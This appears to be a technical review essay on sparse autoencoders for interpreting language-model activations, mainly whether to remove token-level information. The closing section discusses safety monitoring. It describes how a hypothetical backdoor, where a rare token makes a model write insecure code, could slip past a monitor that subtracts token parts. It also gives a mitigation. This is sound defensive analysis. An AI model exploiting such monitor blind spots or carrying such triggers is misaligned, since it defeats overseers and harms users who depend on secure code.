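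This complements the token-injection experiments, which added cue words to text without the reasoning. But the rewriting targeted the token-level SAEs. It removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and no equivalent list existed for Mean-Chunk. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone searching for reasoning wants to find examples without obvious cues. The result is good evidence that the token-level features depended on those words, but weaker evidence that Mean-Chunk's feature doesn't depend on other words the rewriting left in.

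The Temporal SAE had the highest recall on the original passages, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning. A second measure averages how often a detector finds the reasoning without the cues and how often it rejects passages that keep the cues but lack the reasoning. On this measure, BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A detector that never fired would score 50%, so the token-level features of BatchTopK and the Temporal SAE did worse than that, and the chunk-level features of Joint-Chunk did only moderately better.

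### What averaging loses

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used a similar design on a large collection of chatbot conversations. They ran the conversations through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged its activations over each turn. In one turn, the chatbot in the conversation had wrongly given 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Ordinary per-token features indicated digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged features also included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles.

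Turn-averaged features were less useful for identifying a specific text. Given only the descriptions of a text's active features, a language model picked the right text from ten candidates 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest per-token features, which often named particular words. But a judge asked which list described a text's general characteristics more completely chose the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time. That preference depends somewhat on the judge, since one of the four set-ups that Der and colleagues tried gave 50.6%, no better than chance.

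A turn-averaged SAE can't describe individual positions. On single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, which is worse than always outputting zero. The per-token SAE's error was 0.16 on the same scale. Averaging also shrinks brief events. A pattern with a strength of 10 on one token of a 500-token passage adds only 0.02 to the average, so a single "not" barely changes it unless the model carries the word's effect into later tokens.

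Averaging also gives every token the same weight. Der and colleagues cite evidence that models concentrate information at certain positions, such as the full stop that ends a sentence or the last token of a name.

A nested SAE is designed to keep both turn-level and token-level information. Half its features reconstruct the turn's average, and the full set reconstructs each token. Its errors were close to those of the two specialised SAEs, at 0.116 against 0.097 for averages and 0.167 against 0.162 for tokens. But good reconstruction at both scales wasn't enough to give good descriptions. When judges compared completeness, they preferred the nested SAE's features only 31.5% of the time, well behind both specialised SAEs.

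### Separating what earlier context predicts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, divide each activation differently. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, has two steps. An attention module builds a predictable part $x_{p,t}$ as a weighted mixture of codes from earlier tokens. A standard sparse encoder then represents what is left, the novel part:

$$x_t \approx x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}, \qquad x_{n,t} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(D^\top (x_t - x_{p,t})\big),$$

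where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. The current activation determines the weights in the mixture, so the predictable part isn't a pure forecast. If "bank" has occurred before, the module could find the earlier "bank" and reproduce much of the token part from it.

On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length, yet explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. Part of the reason is probably that the mean common to all activations is perfectly predictable and adds a lot of length but no variance.

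Lubana and colleagues also split activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves and compared each half with the codes, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. The predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel codes scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so their codes reflect both halves, but the fast one more. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, which was generally not true of the novel codes or ordinary SAEs.

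The methods in this section and the last one leave very different remainders:

| Method | What it accounts for first | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the token part | the average activation for the current token | topic, word sense, neighbouring words |
| Temporal SAE | whatever the high-level fifth can reconstruct | mostly local detail |
| Subtracting a turn's average | what the tokens of a turn have in common | the current token and brief events |
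| Temporal Feature Analysis | what earlier activations can predict | the current token and new information |

Subtracting the token part and subtracting the predictable part are nearly opposite operations. In "She repaid the loan at the bank", subtracting the token part of "bank" leaves what the financial context contributes. Temporal Feature Analysis would assign most of that context to the predictable part and leave the word "bank" itself as the novelty.

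Both remainders can contain meaningful features. Lubana and colleagues show novel features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, which resemble those of an ordinary SAE. New information can be meaningful, as when a text first mentions a university.

The split may not suit every layer. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about four fifths of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated, and the researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may be appropriate at that depth. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a practical drawback: the attention module adds about 1.07 billion parameters. It instead proposes keeping a single sparse code and learning how long each feature persists, which adds only about 16,000 parameters and avoids deciding in advance that a fifth of the dictionary should be slow.

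### Does meaning change slowly?

The idea that meaning changes more slowly along a text than token-level information is older than SAEs. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) separated the activity of each BERT neuron along a text by how quickly it changed. The slow part worked well only for classifying topics, and the fast part only for identifying parts of speech. *Spectral Probing* (2022) let the probe learn which speeds to use. This probe classified topics with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for unfiltered activations. Keeping only the slowest changes gave 71.2%.

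So topics do change slowly. But a topic label applies to a whole document, and a slow filter would help detect any property that holds throughout a document, because it pools evidence from many tokens. These results don't show that other kinds of meaning change slowly, and *Language Through a Prism* found that dialogue acts, the functions of utterances in a conversation, change at an intermediate speed.

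Much meaning spans even fewer tokens. The word "not" reverses the claim in "The bank did not fail", and a date or a name can state a fact in one or two tokens. Der and colleagues note that conceptual features in per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. The imaginary semantic feature from the first section, which fires on "lender" and on the financial "bank", would do the same, firing on only one of the five words in "The lender raised its rates". The contrastive term would discourage it from joining the high-level fifth and favour a feature that is active throughout financial text, which would track the topic but couldn't pick out the lender.

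Properties that persist through a text but aren't part of its meaning are just as easy to find, and include its language, its use of bullet points and, in code, its indentation style. Bhalla and colleagues used their Temporal SAE to compare chatbot replies that people had chosen with ones they had rejected as harmful. The 15 features that differed most included crime and violent behaviour, but also formal language, quotations, phone numbers and "the word the". They traced some of the stylistic features to length, since rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

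Position in the text also changes slowly. When Lubana and colleagues mapped the predictable codes of chat tokens, the codes were arranged by speaker and by position, changing smoothly from early tokens to late ones. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features that described one text even kept firing in the next, perhaps because the model still held the earlier context.

Researchers could separate meaning from these other persistent properties by varying them independently. For example, they could present several financial and sports reports each as English prose, as French prose and as a table. A feature for finance should be active on all three versions of a financial report and inactive on the sports reports, while a feature for tables should be active on the tables for both topics and inactive on the prose.

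## Does removing the token part also remove meaning?

Subtracting the token part does remove some meaning. A word like "Paris" means nearly the same thing almost every time it occurs, so most of what a model represents about its meaning is in the average activation for that word. Supporters of removal can grant this but argue that researchers lose nothing worth finding, because anyone who sees the word already knows what it usually means. Whether they are right depends on how much of the token part the model had to compute, and on whether later layers treat it differently from the rest of the activation.

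### The argument for removal

The argument has three premises:

1. Features should show what the model has computed.
2. Anyone can find out which token is current by looking at the text, without running the model.
3. The variance that token identity predicts therefore shows nothing that the model has computed.

If all three are true, researchers can train a dictionary on the context part alone without losing anything of interest.

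Some would dispute the view that features should show only what the model has computed. A model also uses information it received from the text, and someone who wants to predict or change its output needs to know about that too. Supporters of the view can reply that this information is already visible in the text, which justifies skipping token features when reading a dictionary but doesn't show that they aren't features.

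The text shows exactly which token is present, but a researcher has to run the model to find the token part $\mu_t$, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The third premise therefore doesn't follow. Token identity can perfectly predict something that took the model several layers to compute, just as the square of a number depends only on the number but still has to be calculated. The inference would also rule out far too much, because the whole text is available without the model and completely determines the activation.

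The conclusion is still safe at the input to the first layer, before the model has computed anything. In deeper layers, whether it is safe depends on what the model has done with the token.

### What the early layers add

Many words reach a model in pieces that have little to do with their meaning. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model's early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the word, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model received it as "Libert" and "arian".

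In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of names and multi-token words, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the current token and the preceding ones. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", the model may be overwriting the two separate words as it builds a representation of the films. The token information may not be fully erased, however, because a linear probe can miss information that is still present.

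This drop in accuracy shows erasure clearly on average, but it is a poor way to detect individual units. They used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. For Llama-2-7b they recovered about 1,800 sequences, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. But the search found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, and for Llama-3-8b only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

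Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7b and gave the model each word both whole and split in two. Near the end of the model, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation for the whole word and the activation at the last piece of the split word. It was 0.91 for "poor" and "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "error" and "err" + "or".

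When two words shared their last piece, copying the output of one early attention layer from the successful run into the failed one closed an average of 53% of the gap in similarity between the failed run's final activation and the other word's. When they shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the feed-forward block in the same layer closed 53% of the gap. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models. The process took one to five layers in models that encode relative position by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position.

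These results support the objection to removal less directly than they seem to. What the model adds to "or" after "po" depends on the previous token, so it belongs to the context part of "or", and subtraction would leave it in place. The comparison with the whole word is more relevant. When "poor" is split into two tokens, the model has to compute its meaning, and it ends up with nearly the same activation as when "poor" is a single token. Yet the meaning counts as context when the word is split and as part of the token when it is whole.

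The tokenizer therefore affects how much meaning subtraction removes. Llama-2-7b receives "Calgary" as "Cal", "g" and "ary". A dictionary trained on context parts could have a feature that fires on "Calgary" but none that fires on the ordinary use of "Paris", only because "Paris" is one token. Researchers could treat both words the same way by subtracting an average for each whole word, but this would remove the meaning of "Calgary" as well.

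A supporter of removal might reply that retrieving a stored meaning is not computation, and some recent models do separate the two by design. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that looks up stored vectors for the last few tokens so that the rest of the network doesn't have to reconstruct common local patterns. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such modules in two of its blocks. But even there, a gate compares the stored vector with the current context and suppresses it when the two don't match, so those few tokens alone don't determine what reaches the activation.

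Busigin and Pinter argue that ordinary models don't retrieve whole words from a discrete store. When they scaled the feed-forward block's output up or down, the similarity to the whole word changed smoothly, without a threshold. But adding a retrieved vector at partial strength would probably have a gradual effect too, so this result doesn't settle the question. In any case, the model learned in training whatever it has stored about a word, and a researcher may well want to know what that is.

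### The usual meaning of "Paris"

Suppose activations have a direction for France. The activation for "Paris" has a strength of 8 along this direction when the word means the French capital, as it does in 95% of its uses, and 2 when it means the town in Texas. The activation for "President" has a strength of 5 in the 10% of the word's uses that concern France, and 0 in the rest.

| Token and use | Strength | Average for the token | Context part |
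|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", in France | 8 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| "Paris", in Texas | 2 | 7.7 | −5.7 |
| "president", of France | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| "president", of another country | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the token part is subtracted, a France feature would fire strongly on the French president and hardly at all on the French capital. The context part of "Paris" is largest along the France direction when the word refers to the city in Texas rather than the one in France. The Texan uses make up 5% of the total but account for 95% of the squared length of the context parts of "Paris" along this direction. A dictionary trained on the context parts could learn a feature for "Paris, but not the French one" more easily than a feature for France that includes Paris.

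Models represent such facts about a word without help from the surrounding text. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, gave Llama-2-7b city and country names, each after the same phrase, "She travelled to". They tested, for example, whether the activation for Athens, minus that for Greece, plus that for China, was closest to the one for Beijing. Such calculations gave the right capital 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first multiplied the activations by the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words. Since the phrase was always the same, the relation between capital and country had to come from the names themselves. For common capitals, accuracy was slightly higher without the phrase.

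A different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding". A word's form and its meaning therefore seem to lie along partly different directions. Subtracting the token part removes both. A researcher who wants to remove only spelling features could try removing just the directions that the token-copying heads read. So far, the evidence for this separation comes from one model.

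Even if readers already know that Paris is in France, as supporters of removal can point out, they don't know whether the model has learned it, and it may not have learned where an obscure town is. The token part can also hold associations that nobody expects. If a model linked a certain surname with dishonesty in every context, that link would be in the token part, and a dictionary of context parts wouldn't show it at that name.

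### Word meaning in brain prediction

fMRI research also suggests that word meanings make up much of what is useful in a model's activations. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used GPT2-XL and fMRI recordings from the Pereira dataset. They trained a regression to predict brain responses from the model's activations for the original sentences. Then they gave the model altered versions of the test sentences and checked how well the regression still predicted the responses to the originals.

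| What the model received | Correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Same words in a different order | 0.27–0.32 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Function words only, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Losing the content words hurt the predictions far more than losing the word order. Topic alone was also not enough for good predictions. The paraphrases did well even though they shared, on average, less than half their words with the originals, so the predictions depended on meaning and not only on particular words.

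Kauf and colleagues represented each sentence by the activation at its final full stop. The token part of a full stop is the same in every sentence, so subtracting it would shift all the activations equally and leave the regression's predictions unchanged. Everything that predicted brain responses was in the context part, including word meanings that the model had carried forward from earlier positions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that subtracting the token part would destroy most of the match with the brain.

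This weakens the objection somewhat. Subtraction removes the usual meaning of "Paris" from the word itself but not from the tokens after it, where a France feature could still fire. Kauf and colleagues found similar results when they averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence. The token parts do differ between sentences in that version, but averaging mixes them with the context parts. Kauf and colleagues also chose the test sentences at random, which Hadidi and colleagues showed inflates scores on these recordings.

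### What later layers read

A later layer receives the sum of the two parts. If a neuron has input weights $w$ and threshold $b$, it fires when

$$w \cdot \mu_t + w \cdot c_{t,i} > b.$$

Suppose a neuron fires when the strength along the France direction exceeds 4. It fires for "Paris" in France, where the strength is 8, and for the president of France, where it is 5, but not for the other two cases in the table. A feature based only on the context part would have strengths of 0.3 and 4.5 in the first two cases, so it would separate cases that this neuron doesn't distinguish.

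Context also shares directions with the words themselves. Houghton and colleagues separated the effects of a word, its grammatical class and the combination of the two. The combination effect is what "walk" used as a verb adds beyond the general effects of "walk" and of verbs, so it belongs to the context part. They found that 7–24% of its squared length lay in the space spanned by the other two effects, compared with at most about 6% expected by chance. A layer that reads a shared direction receives a mixture of word and context.

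An ordinary SAE may also learn features that the model doesn't use. Measures of variance can't show whether the model uses a feature from either kind of dictionary, because they show only what the feature varies with. A feature might explain a lot of variance along a direction that no later layer uses, or very little along a direction that changes the output. This problem is separate from the ambiguity of shared variance and would remain even if token and context were uncorrelated.

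To find out what a feature does, researchers have to delete it (ablation) or strengthen it (steering) and see whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ablated features whose directions promote a group of related output tokens, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezing". They call these features semantic, though their criteria also favour features that promote different spellings of one word. They tested 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the text that activated each feature most, they measured how much ablating it changed the model's score for the feature's top token, and compared this with the effect of ablating another feature of matched size at the same position. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median changes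 were 0.8–7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02–0.13 for the others.

Liu and Deng also compared feature directions with the model's input and output vectors for each token. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features recognise particular input tokens. These features become negligible after the first third of the model, while features that promote particular output tokens grow to more than half of those in the last layer. A feature that looks tied to a token may therefore help the model produce its next word. Token share wouldn't show this, because it measures only a feature's link with the current token.

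Editing activations could test the case for removal more directly. Researchers could take the activation at "Paris" in "She lives in Paris", replace the token part with that of "Rome" and keep the context part. If the model then named Italy as her country, it would be getting the country from the token part. They could also ablate features from a dictionary of context parts and from an ordinary one, and compare how specific the effects are. In both tests, the altered activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces. Ablating a feature might also have no effect because the feature has a duplicate elsewhere in the activation.

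### Keeping the token part in a separate table

The current token can also help people recognise what a feature is about. Dooms and Wilhelm found features for names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" harder to interpret in their earlier SAEs without token directions, because these features tended not to fire on the name itself. They mentioned this only in passing and gave no figures, and removing directions from an encoder isn't the same as subtracting each token's average. But the finding fits the threshold example, in which a detector needs both parts of the activation to recognise France.

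The lookup table avoids this problem because the encoder still receives the whole activation, and the table stores what the features no longer need to represent. A defender of this method can therefore argue that the objections about lost meaning apply only to discarding the token part.

That reply is mostly right, but the table doesn't break the token part down. The entry for "Paris" is one vector, which may combine information about France, capital cities, proper nouns and the word's spelling. An ordinary dictionary might represent the same content with several features, some of which it would also use for "Lyon" or "Rome". Researchers could recover some of these features by training a second, small dictionary on the table's entries.

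Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, take the opposite approach and tie features to tokens on purpose. Their SAE has as many features as the model has tokens. To the usual reconstruction error they add the term

$$-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_v$ is the fixed input vector for token $v$. The term pulls each feature towards the nearest token, which then gives the feature its name.

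This barely affected reconstruction. With 32 active features, both VASAE and a standard SAE explained 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 small and 93.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. Fixing the directions exactly at the token vectors made reconstructions worse than always predicting the mean. In the first 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, 89–94% of VASAE's features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to some token. No feature of the standard SAE reached that level. In Llama-3.1-8B, 93% of VASAE's features reached it at the first layer, but alignment was weaker in the middle layers and unstable at the end.

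These percentages count every entry in the dictionary, including any that never fire. Training can move those entries onto token vectors without affecting the reconstruction, so the percentages among only the features that the SAE uses would be more informative.

A feature named after a token doesn't have to fire on that token. In a sentence about a cafe on Baker Street, GPT-2 features named "location", "Street" and "corner" were active around the address, although "location" isn't in the sentence. The input vector for "location" seems to serve here as a direction for places in general. So researchers shouldn't dismiss a feature just because its direction is close to a token's, since it can still carry meaning. But Zhang and colleagues stress that the name is only a starting point. It takes different evidence to show that information can be read from a feature, that the model uses the feature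 in a computation, and that changing the feature controls the output.

### Discovery, circuit tracing and monitoring

Removing the token part is most attractive when researchers are reading through a dictionary to find features they didn't expect. Features for single tokens are easy to predict and take up reading time. Training on the context part, or with a lookup table, should leave more room for features that depend on the surrounding text. Removal is less attractive for studying the information and assumptions a model encodes about particular words, since the token part is the obvious place to look for them.

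In circuit tracing, researchers follow an output back through the features and components that produced it, which requires the whole activation. If the token part of "Paris" leads the model to answer "France", a dictionary of context parts would leave the most important step unexplained. A lookup table suits this work better because its entries have known triggers. One reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's post pointed out that when a later feature reads a table entry, the only information passing between them is the current token. If several tokens have similar entries, as numbers might, the later feature is probably reading that group rather than one token. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that they were partly motivated by reports of disappointing circuits, in which a feature turned out to represent just a name such as "Mary".

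People who monitor a model for dangerous behaviour also have to deal with too much output. Anthropic researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They called many of the features "boring" because those features concern syntax or the particular tokens a model uses to express a decision. A 1,000-token transcript with 100 active features per token would give a monitor 100,000 activations to consider. Hiding the token features would shorten that list considerably.

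A monitor that excludes the token part could miss a hidden trigger. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a certain rare token appears. If the token always has this effect, the signal at that position is part of the token's average activation, so subtracting the average removes the signal. The monitor might still detect the signal's effects at later positions, once the model has begun to act on it.

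Token parts don't change from one text to the next, so a safety team could reduce this risk by searching them once for suspicious associations before releasing the model, then monitoring only the context parts while the model runs. The search would be a large task for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, though automated scoring could do much of it. The search would miss a trigger made of two ordinary tokens, but the trigger's effect would be in the context part, which the team would still be monitoring.
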